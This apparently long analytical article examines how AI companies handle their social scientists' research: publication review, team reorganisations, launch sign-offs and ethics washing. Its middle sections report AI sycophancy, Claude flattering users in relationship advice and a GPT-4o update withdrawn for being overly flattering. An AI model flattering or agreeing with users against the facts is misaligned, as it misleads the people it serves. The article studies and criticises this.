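Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Chatterji had given critics a similar answer in a January interview with the Financial Times. According to *OpenAI tvrdi*, a report on the interview by the Croatian news site tportal, he said better data now lets his economists study what is really happening instead of only theories.

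This could explain why OpenAI dropped the long-run forecasts, which even Saunders considers premature, but not why it would drop a comparison of men and women, or of cities and villages. Those are descriptive studies of usage data, a very applied kind of economics. But "sidelined" can mean anything from an idea that nobody pursued to a finished paper that was never published, and the two would deserve very different criticism.

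### What the team has published since

OpenAI still publishes research on job losses. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts more than 900 occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the work still needs a person, and whether lower prices would increase demand. It puts 18% of US jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% "may see declining employment", 12% could grow and 46% are likely to see less change.

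The estimates are rough, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged how essential people are to each occupation and how much demand would rise if prices fell by 10%. For teachers, it estimated that demand responds to price roughly half as strongly as a study in Wisconsin had found. Underestimating this response makes job losses look more likely, so the error would not make OpenAI look better.

OpenAI's public summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), is softer than the report. The report says that the 24% of jobs it expects to "reorganize" may also see declining employment. The summary keeps the label but leaves out the declining employment, saying only that some activities could need less labour. It also gives software developers and teachers as plausible examples of this group. Axios, which saw the study first, lists developers among the jobs that could grow and teachers among those facing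 the least immediate change in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). Researchers who get the wording they want in a paper can still see it softened in the summary, which more people will read.

OpenAI's August report on how businesses use ChatGPT also included two unflattering results that the company could have left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, found one of them in a small table on page 35. After the researchers controlled for other factors, companies with more revenue per employee did not use ChatGPT measurably more. The revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so the table can't show whether the product later made them money. The other result is a graph showing that total business use barely grew between October and December 2025.

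The first page lists two of the five authors, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, with their universities, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania. A footnote explains that they worked as paid contractors for OpenAI. Readers who miss the footnote could mistake the report for an independent study. Forlini also wonders whether the researchers found more than they published, and readers can't tell from the report.

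The rest of the team's recent work is mostly about how AI changes tasks:

- OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), from June, presents a study of Codex, the company's coding agent.
- OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) followed in July. In a sample of more than 800,000 messages, 16.8% of those about work concerned tasks that belong to another occupation.
- OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), from September, looks at which of those tasks become a regular part of people's work.
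- OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found shifting demand for freelancers, and larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

In Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed*, Chatterji says his team of roughly a dozen people is expected to find important problems for itself. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains how the team chooses topics, which include layoffs, but not who approves a finished draft.

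These publications show that OpenAI does not block all bad news about jobs. It is still plausible that the company avoids some subjects and softens others. Insiders made versions of this claim to two news organisations, although the same people may have spoken to both.

### "Inconvenient truths" at Anthropic

Deep Ganguli, who started Anthropic's societal-impacts team, told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have incentives not to publicise. He wants to share them with Anthropic's leaders and the public, but Anthropic approves what the team publishes.

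Ganguli's promise shows what he intends, and it would make a refusal more awkward for Anthropic. The papers Anthropic has released are better evidence, and Saunders gives two examples with unwelcome findings. In one study, some users regretted personal decisions they had left to Claude. In another, junior engineers who used AI did not finish their tasks much faster, and they showed less understanding of the work when the researchers quizzed them.

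The promise and the papers cannot show which studies, if any, Anthropic has blocked. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page shows 25 posts by the team, but that count excludes any study the company stopped from being published. Even Ganguli might not know about a study that a cautious colleague never proposed.

Saunders also points out that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad results, so a paper on the dangers of powerful AI may do the company little harm. The study of junior engineers is a better test of its willingness to publish unfavourable findings, because it gives customers a reason to doubt the product. Saunders adds that Anthropic does not volunteer everything, since an internal survey of its employees became public in April 2026 through a leak.

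### Meta's research on its users' wellbeing

Outsiders know more about Meta because its internal documents became public. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on research that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left the company, which was then called Facebook. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. It added that on 11 of 12 difficulties, including loneliness, girls who struggled with them said more often that Instagram helped than harmed. It then released two of the slide decks with its own notes. Some of the company's objections were fair, and what teenagers say about Instagram can't establish what it does to them. But other scientists could weigh the objections only because Haugen had leaked the research.

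A 2020 experiment could have provided stronger evidence. Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Reuters described the experiment in November 2025, using a court filing by US school districts that were suing Meta. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the results. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed.

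The method had a weakness, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better. Meta could have published the result with that warning and let others repeat the experiment. The filing is also one side's case in a lawsuit, and that side's lawyers chose which internal messages to quote.

The leak may have made Meta more secretive. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. As with Anthropic's 25 posts, the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies the company refused.

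### A model agreement

A researcher can ask for better publication terms before accepting a job, and a company can offer them to all its researchers if it wants people to believe its research. The table gives suggested wording for five clauses. No AI company is publicly known to have given all five to its own employees.

| Clause | Suggested wording | Known adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | The employer may require changes only to protect personal data, security or named trade secrets, to obey the law, or to correct specific errors. | Anthropic used a similar closed list for its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. OpenAI's terms for outside economists also allow review for "appropriate context". |
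| Deadline | The employer replies in writing within 30 days. If it does not, the researcher may publish. | None known |
| Preregistration | The team files its question, method and main analysis with an outside registry before it sees the results. | Meta and its academic partners, for the 2020 election study |
| Register of stopped studies | Every year the employer publishes the subject of each study it stopped or delayed by more than six months, with the reason. | None known |
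| Publishing after leaving | Former staff may publish their opinions at once, and may finish papers under the same review rules as before. | OpenAI, in small part: it said in 2024 that it would not take vested shares from leavers who refused to sign its exit terms. |

The list of grounds works only if someone other than the communications team applies it. Communications staff should see a paper early enough to prepare for questions, but a senior researcher from another department should settle disputes. A paper's authors should also approve its public summary. Under that rule, OpenAI's economists could have objected when the summary left out "declining employment".

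A deadline can also address Kwon's concern about solutions. Announcing a security flaw before the software company has fixed it can put people at risk, so many security researchers give the company 90 days and then publish whether or not it has finished. An AI company could have the same 90 days when it is working on a remedy, for example for a chatbot that encourages dependence. Nobody can remedy job losses in 90 days, so a paper about them should come out on the normal schedule.

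Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to change their question after seeing unwelcome results. Some registries keep a plan private for a fixed period, which protects it from competitors. Much research on usage data is exploratory, and a team that had to predict every pattern in advance would miss the unexpected ones. Teams can instead preregister the main test and label the rest as exploratory.

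Drug research shows why a register of stopped studies is needed. Saunders recalls that pharmaceutical companies left failed trials unpublished for decades until reforms forced them to disclose more, and that compliance is still incomplete. An AI company should enter a study in the register as soon as a researcher gets access to the data. If it waits for a finished draft, managers can avoid the register by stopping the work before the draft is done. Where even the subject is secret, an outside trustee could hold the entry. A register would also protect companies from unfair accusations. OpenAI could have used one to show which of Sun's five projects had started, and why they ended.

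People who leave a company need protection from two kinds of contract. A non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even with public information. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 complaint in which a group that included former OpenAI staff accused the company of using such agreements to silence concerns. A confidentiality agreement is easier to justify because it protects users and trade secrets, but it can also block publication of a finished result.

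Brundage could explain his reasons freely, and Altman commented on a draft. But an economist whose argument depends on millions of private conversations can't take the evidence to a new job. The clause should therefore let former staff keep the summary tables that privacy reviewers have already cleared, along with the analysis code. It should also let them accept help from their old employer without giving it a new veto over what they publish. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his later work, and he hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence.

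## Getting findings into decisions and surviving reorganisation

A company can let its researchers publish freely and still ignore what they find. A finding can change a model or a launch only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, in a form that person can use, before the decision is made.

### Four routes to a decision

If a psychologist at an AI company finds that its chatbot tends to take the user's side in quarrels with a partner, the most direct remedy is to change the training. The psychologist needs a definition that an automated grader can apply, example conversations, and a colleague on the training team willing to use them. A finding that arrives just after a training run has to wait for the next one.

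The company could also change its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the model. For example, it could forbid businesses to sell the chatbot as a couples' therapist. Enforcement staff would need wording they can apply consistently and some way to detect breaches. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes an ethics specialist at a business-software company whose work included turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic clients. Anthropic also relied on usage-policy enforcement to deal with the spam network it found with Clio, and it could respond quickly because it already had staff who could ban the accounts.

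At the release review, the psychologist needs a result before the launch date, an agreed score below which the model is not ready, and someone in the room with the authority to delay the launch. Without an agreed score, the psychologist is asking people to delay a launch they have planned for because of a concern they are hearing for the first time.

An executive's attention is often the fastest route, because an executive can order any of these changes. It is also the least dependable, because the executive may leave or become interested in something else. The researcher needs access and a case short enough to make in a few minutes, and luck plays a part. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) reports an interview participant's account of a chief executive who became interested in responsible AI, the industry's term for work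 on bias and other harms, after attending an academic conference.

### How a study of personal advice changed Claude's training

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the training route from start to finish for sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or praising them more than they deserve.

1. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in about 38,000 of these the person wanted advice on what to do in their own life.
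2. An automated classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.
3. The researchers chose to work on relationships, because far more people asked about them than about spirituality.
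4. They looked for what set the behaviour off. People argued with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people argued and in 9% where they did not.
5. They wrote artificial scenarios based on these patterns, such as a user who criticises Claude's first assessment or supplies a flood of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution.
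6. They tested the new models on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. The new model read the older model's replies as its own and had to continue, which makes it harder to change course.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice in this test. It also improved on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

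Choosing relationships was sensible because they accounted for 12% of the advice conversations but, based on the published percentages, about a third of the sycophantic ones. The researchers also did not have to persuade strangers to use their results, because the authors include members of the societal-impacts team as well as Alex Tamkin, who had moved from that team to alignment, and Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on emotional reliance before she joined Anthropic.

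This is the best public example of a social finding that altered a model. The date and the change in training are documented, and the authors recognise their work in the result. The example also partly answers the societal-impacts team's 2025 complaint that too little of its research reached the products.

It is less clear how much the new training data achieved. Anthropic says many things change between models, so it can't attribute the improvement to one of them. It could find out by training two copies of a smaller model, one with the new scenarios and one without. The final test may also overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked conversations in which the new model's predecessors had done badly. Claude graded the results at each stage, although people checked a small subset by hand.

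Other tests of the same model were less encouraging. Expert testers still found "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the behaviour the new scenarios targeted, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), which reports on the model's system card (the document a company publishes about a model's tests and risks). On Anthropic's standard behavioural audit, the model scored about the same as earlier ones.

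Part of the problem may be that the diagnosis is incomplete. The rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations was 16 percentage points above the average, but the fact that people argued more often in them (21% against 15%) would account for only about half a point. Unless arguing has a much stronger effect in those conversations, something else about them must matter more, perhaps that Claude gets only one side of the story. A psychologist who studies couples could help find out what it is.

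Anthropic has also turned concerns about users' well-being into tests that it runs on new models. In one test, a model has to recover from an older model's poor replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. In July 2026 the system card for Claude Opus 5 listed user well-being among the areas tested, and Anthropic judged the model comparable to Opus 4.8 across that group of tests. With a standing test, a psychologist doesn't have to win the same argument before every launch, but someone still has to decide how bad a score must be to delay a launch.

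### The GPT-4o launch that testers doubted

OpenAI had no such test when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update scored well in the company's evaluations, and users liked it in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to imitate the user), but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

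OpenAI had to choose between positive numbers and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update. The model turned out to be so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

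A psychologist could have predicted that the A/B test would miss this problem, because people often enjoy flattery at the time. The testers noticed it but had no data to weigh against the A/B results. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to delay a launch when a certain number of testers had serious doubts, their impressions would have counted as evidence. The company changed its procedure only after the failure became public.

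### What 110 interviews show about daily work

Five interview studies published between 2019 and 2024 suggest that such problems are common. Together they include 110 interviews, mostly with people who worked on responsible AI or technology ethics.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI programmes, and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees frequently complained about timing. Product teams were usually friendly, but they often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when a serious change would have meant missing the launch date. The specialists had better experiences when they joined at the ideas stage.

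The same interviews show how a demand for numbers can keep a reasonable concern from being acted on. One doctoral student interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that concrete while there, so the company's default remained growth. Another participant recommended that engineers use tools for measuring fairness. The engineers asked for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, but the harder question was what fairness meant for that product.

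*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) included a larger share of social scientists. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people, ten of whom had studied social science, from 19 organisations. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Participants said qualitative work had low priority, partly because engineering teams lacked the skills for it. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out.

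Formal procedures help, but only to a limited extent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at eight US technology companies, conducted between February and July 2023. Some companies required an ethics review before launch, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. Product teams there came to expect it and thought about harms earlier. Senior managers read the review documents closely and sometimes questioned whether a team had selected its data to look good.

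Yet the reviewers had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined procedures recalled being told before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Many participants accepted a limited role and thought product managers should make the final decision, which leaves even a specialist who runs an excellent test in a service role.

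Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff made progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, and that other concerns rarely got priority. Bias in a speech recogniser is easy to present as a quality problem, since the product fails for some customers. Emotional dependence is harder to present that way, because a product may look very good when people can't stop using it.

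Metcalf and colleagues anticipated this in 2019, drawing on ethnographic fieldwork and interviews with 17 people, most with technical backgrounds, at large companies with offices in California. They argued that three beliefs common in the industry could absorb ethics work: that the industry's talented people are the best judges of what to do, that technology can fix most problems, and that the market decides what is worth doing. One participant said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. This argument can win a budget, but it also implies that harms that cost the company nothing can wait.

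Wang and colleagues asked what had persuaded companies to do more responsible-AI work. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. All 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned the law. The other motives concerned the company's finances and legal form, its commercial success, its culture and leading individuals, and how easy the work was to do. One company was doing responsible-AI work but kept quiet about it for fear that journalists would find it inadequate.

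Reorganisations especially harm people with little formal power. An ethics specialist who has spent a year winning over four engineers may lose all four to other teams in a week, whereas a product manager who gets a new boss still controls a product. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what his predecessors had already tried.

The specialists also took personal risks. Dave (a pseudonym) started the ethics work at one company and left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Participants thought that colleagues from marginalised groups felt such pressure more. Wang and colleagues also heard that a company often has only one responsible-AI team, so anyone who falls out with its manager has no other team to join.

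These studies are an imperfect guide to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Nearly all the interviews took place before the end of 2023, and many participants worked at social-media companies, banks or business-software firms. They came from engineering, law and product management as well as the social sciences, so their difficulties were not specific to psychologists or sociologists. People who agreed to talk may also have been unusually frustrated or secure. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

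The newer cases suggest that one barrier is gone. Psychologists can now get the kind of number the intern lacked, by having a language model score tens of thousands of conversations for something as vague as sycophancy. The same score can be used directly in training. But the GPT-4o launch repeated the older pattern almost exactly: the people who raised concerns did so late, with no agreed measure and no authority to stop the launch. The newer evidence also comes mainly from the companies, which are more likely to describe a finding they used than one they ignored.

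### Five teams that companies closed or broke up

A team can lose all its ways of influencing decisions when the company reorganises. The table covers five well-known cases. Google's team continued but lost both its leaders within three months.

| Team | When | Size | Stated reason | Where staff went | Where duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | No firm figure | Google said it had accepted one leader's resignation and that the other had broken security rules | Both leaders left the company; most others stayed at first | A larger responsible-AI group under Marian Croak, an engineering executive |
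| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Moving the work into product teams, then company-wide job cuts | Most moved elsewhere in Microsoft; the last members lost their jobs | Product teams, under rules from a separate Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | No firm figure; earlier job cuts had shrunk it | Bringing staff closer to product development | Mostly to generative AI products, some to AI infrastructure | The same teams |
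| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | No firm figure | Its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams | Some projects to Mission Alignment |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams; its head became "chief futurist" | OpenAI said staff would do similar work in their new teams |

The dispute at Google began with a paper on the risks of large language models. The company wanted Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. It dismissed Mitchell two months later. The team still existed, but its remaining members had seen what could happen to people who insisted on publishing.

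The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft executives had wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. During the 2022 reorganisation, a vice-president, John Montgomery, told the Ethics and Society team that its work was not going away and would move closer to the products. Five months later the company eliminated what was left of the team. The Office of Responsible AI continued to write principles and rules, but Ethics and Society had helped designers and engineers apply them, and that work was much easier to lose without anyone noticing.

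OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote its stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. A month later, the team was due to inherit some of AGI Readiness's projects. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it had seven employees when it was disbanded. A project that started under Brundage could have lost its team twice in about a year and a half. Even if each move was reasonable, someone would have had to explain the project to a new manager both times.

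### Embedding or abolition?

Companies that break up a team often say its members will have more influence inside product teams. This can be true, since people who work beside engineers see decisions earlier. But a company would also say this if it wanted to end the work without announcing it.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and the company agreed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin's main concern was that no single team had an overall view any more.

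The company had already reorganised that summer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety while OpenAI merged safety with research. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would run both. This might bring safety staff closer to the people who train models, but it also makes one person responsible for both sides when they disagree.

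Preparedness was a mainly technical team, but the argument about it applies equally to psychologists and economists. The word "disbanded" settles little. An employee, or an outsider with good sources, can learn more by checking five things after the next major release:

- whether each of the old team's duties has a named owner
- how much of their time the transferred staff still spend on those duties
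- whether the regular tests and reports have continued
- whether the staff can still take a disagreement above the product manager
- who looks for harms that fall between two teams' subjects.

A company has embedded its social scientists if the tests continue and the staff have kept their time and authority. If a former social scientist now works full-time on making a product more popular, the company has abolished the social science job, even though it still employs the person. This check should wait for a release, because most promises about shared responsibility are easy to keep until there is a deadline.

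OpenAI's economists passed part of this test. They have a named head, have grown in number and continue to publish, although former colleagues have complained about which subjects they avoid. Much less is public about the rest of AGI Readiness. Meta also did not publish enough about its former responsible-AI staff for outsiders to tell whether their old duties continued in the generative AI group.

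Conversely, an organisation can keep a team but remove part of its subject, as the British government did with bias in 2025. Such a change would show up in a list of the team's duties but not in a staff count.

### Protections to build in beforehand

A company that wants its social research to survive a reorganisation should plan for this while relations are good. The arrangements below would suit either an embedded researcher or a separate unit, and none requires giving researchers control of the company.

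The strongest way to get findings into decisions is a required sign-off. A new model or major feature could not launch until a named specialist had confirmed that the agreed tests on people were complete and the results acceptable. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran for 13 small groups, several groups went further and asked for a veto that nobody could overrule. They wanted it to cover whether a product should use AI at all.

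A senior executive should be able to overrule a refusal, but only in writing, with reasons that go to the board. An absolute veto would be hard to defend in this field, where the evidence is often uncertain and specialists disagree. With a written override, OpenAI could have released the version of GPT-4o that felt wrong to its testers only if they approved it or an executive took responsibility for overruling them. Two people should share the sign-off so that the pressure Dave described does not fall on one. The company should also agree the tests and thresholds before anyone sees the results.

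A sign-off can turn into box-ticking if a company introduces it too suddenly or applies it to too much. In some companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, reviews began as optional and became compulsory once leaders supported them. This gave reviewers time to learn which questions were useful. A company could begin with features aimed at children or lonely people, where psychological evidence is most obviously relevant, and exempt small changes.

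The researchers produce most of their findings between launches, so they also need written replies to their recommendations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said that clients had failed to carry out some of their recommendations. Refusing a recommendation can be correct, but a researcher who never hears the reason can't improve the next proposal. The reply should give the decision and the reason for it, name the person responsible, and set a date for checking the result.

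The company should keep all the replies in one register that outlasts the teams. A manager taking over a team could then see which promises were still unfinished. The intern with three bosses could have looked up what others had already tried. The register would also make it easier to trace a model change back to the finding behind it, which is difficult today even for employees.

Funding should be protected for longer than a year. Some of the people interviewed in 2023 had watched their teams shrink as the economy weakened, and one said that such work could be "wiped out overnight". A study that follows teenagers for two years can't survive if the company reopens its budget every quarter. A three-year commitment should cover computing time, access to data and payments to participants as well as salaries. Wang and colleagues found that outside grants had let some company teams pursue longer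 projects on fairness. A company that can't commit its own money for three years could therefore help its researchers apply for such grants.

A guaranteed budget reduces flexibility, and the company may pay for a study after its question has stopped mattering. The company could let the unit's head change projects but stop other departments from taking the money. Funding alone won't produce influence, as the history of the genome project's ethics programme shows.

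Finally, the researchers need a sponsor who does not run a product. Participants in the study by Metcalf and colleagues disagreed about who this should be. A chief technical officer can help with access to engineers, while a general counsel has the authority to demand changes but will think first about legal liability. A head of communications or government affairs is a poor choice, because unwelcome findings make that person's job harder. A chief scientist is probably the best candidate in most AI companies, provided they aren't also responsible for the launch date.

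The sponsor should attend release reviews and have the right to bring an unresolved disagreement to the board. Since executives leave too, the unit's head should meet a board member or trustee on a fixed schedule, without the sponsor present. When the sponsor leaves, the company should name a successor before the sponsor's last day, and the sponsor and successor should go through the register together.

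## Telling real contribution from reputation management

Job applicants, journalists and regulators usually can't see whether a company acts on its researchers' recommendations, so they have to judge from public evidence, much of which the company produces.

### Ethics washing and "ethics bashing"

When Google's advisory council was falling apart in 2019, The Verge reported that the academic Ben Wagner saw the technology industry's ethics boards and charters as "ethics washing", a strategy to avoid government regulation. If he is right, a board can serve its purpose without giving useful advice, as long as lawmakers decide they don't need to act.

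Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes how companies might manage their reputations by drawing attention to individual engineers' choices and technical problems such as biased algorithms, and away from questions about power and profit. For example, a company might pay psychologists to study how its chatbot should talk to lonely people, while nobody asks whether the company should sell them companionship at all.

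Elettra Bietti criticises both the companies and some of their critics in an essay in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021). She uses "ethics bashing" to mean dismissing ethics as a weak alternative to law or justice. She argues that laws contain moral choices and that anyone who calls a company's conduct unjust is already making a moral argument.

The term may sound like a defence of company ethics teams, but Bietti thinks that most of their work fails on moral grounds:

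- Work that a company funds and controls mainly serves the company, so it does little for society.
- The company doesn't value moral enquiry for its own sake.
- Even honest and useful work can mislead people if the company presents it as the answer to a larger problem.

Her example of the last point is Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on controversial posts. Its rulings may be fair, but the board also draws attention away from the algorithms that determine what people see.

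The claim about social benefit is too sweeping. Anthropic's study of relationship advice led the company to retrain Claude, and users benefit if it flatters them less. The point about misleading people is harder to answer because it also applies to good research. A company can truthfully advertise a less flattering chatbot without mentioning how many hours people spend talking to it.

Critics who call all company ethics work a sham may also discourage the good kind, because a manager who expects critics to dismiss any ethics team has less reason to fund a good one. Fear of bad publicity motivated companies in the interviews by Wang and colleagues, but it can also deter them, since an imperfect attempt may attract criticism that doing nothing would have avoided. One participant's organisation had won a public ethics award and felt that it had to live up to it. This evidence is thin, and companies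 have an obvious interest in saying that criticism does harm.

### When is an ethics office only symbolic?

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines ethics washing as advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it sufficiently. This behavioural definition suits outsiders, who can observe conduct more easily than motives. It excludes companies that behave badly but don't advertise a commitment to ethics.

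Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it has no power over the rest of the organisation. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory of how departments influence one another. An office has power if it meets three conditions:

- It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, such as how the public will react to a product.
- Nobody else could easily do its work.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other teams and that the organisation would soon run into trouble without it.

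Google's advisory council would have failed on centrality. Its members were unpaid outsiders, and development teams could have ignored their advice.

Centrality is a strict test for a research team. Anthropic could probably close its societal-impacts team and still train the next Claude on time, yet the team has changed how Anthropic trains the model. Biddle and colleagues allow for degrees of power, but a decision that changed because of a finding is better evidence of real contribution than the company's dependence on the team.

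An ethics office with real authority can still be a form of ethics washing. It may have too few staff to oversee a large company, or it may enforce its rules except when a deadline is close. In the worst case, it enforces some rules while helping managers hide misconduct elsewhere.

### What OpenAI's vocabulary can and cannot show

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studies how OpenAI talks about ethics in public. It draws on 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. It also checks 180 research publications and closely examines 30 that used a form of the word "ethics".

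The researchers grouped related words into 75 concepts, such as safety, and counted how often each concept appeared each year. Software then sorted phrases with similar meanings into themes. The researchers also read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8%, used the word "ethics" in any form, and most of those used it once. In 2024, the peak year, "ethics" appeared 7 times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

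The word was more common in research publications, at 17.2%. Of the three publications that used it most, two had co-authors from outside OpenAI. The third was *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the 2019 paper that argued for hiring social scientists. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that working with outsiders gives OpenAI more reason to discuss ethics explicitly.

The counts of "ethics" on the website are slightly inconsistent. The yearly figures add up to 16, while the article-by-article reading implies at least 21 uses, but the word is rare by either count.

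Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing, but word counts can't establish that because words change meaning. The researchers noticed this with "policy", which was very common in 2017 because, in reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Later it more often meant rules for companies and users.

The definition of ethics washing is also a problem. If it requires a company to advertise its ethics, a company that avoids the word "ethics" seems to be doing the opposite. Biddle and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include decisions about what is "safe enough", and by that standard OpenAI constantly advertises its ethics. To call this ethics washing, though, they would need to know whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, and they leave that question to future research.

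OpenAI's work on emotional reliance shows why it matters to compare a company's wording with what it changes. The work deals with users' relationships and obligations, and it added a required test for future models, but someone counting words would probably classify it as safety rather than ethics. Conversely, a company could add "ethical" to every article on its website without changing a product.

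The study is more useful as evidence of whose expertise OpenAI emphasises. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety and alignment favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and affected communities. Many of OpenAI's advertised research jobs require coding, which fits this argument, but the company's vocabulary may reflect who already works there.

### The 2026 dispute over philosophers

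In 2026 the argument about ethics washing turned to the philosophers AI companies were hiring. *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, described the departures from philosophy departments as a "haemorrhaging". The scale is uncertain. Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the trend for The Economist, said in KALW's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he could not get good numbers.

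The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. Without knowing their names or duties, outsiders can't tell whether these people were on staff or only advised the company briefly.

Peter Godfrey-Smith told Observer that the companies were "hiring good people". Camilo Pino, a Chilean philosopher, says in El Destape's *Los filósofos escriben el “alma” de la IA* that they hire most of these philosophers for ethics washing. He describes the philosophers' actual work as technical, such as helping models to identify questions they can't answer reliably.

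Alice Crary, of the New School for Social Research, made a similar accusation in the title of an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. The Week summarises another worry, that hiring philosophers makes a company's models seem advanced enough to need the attention of serious people.

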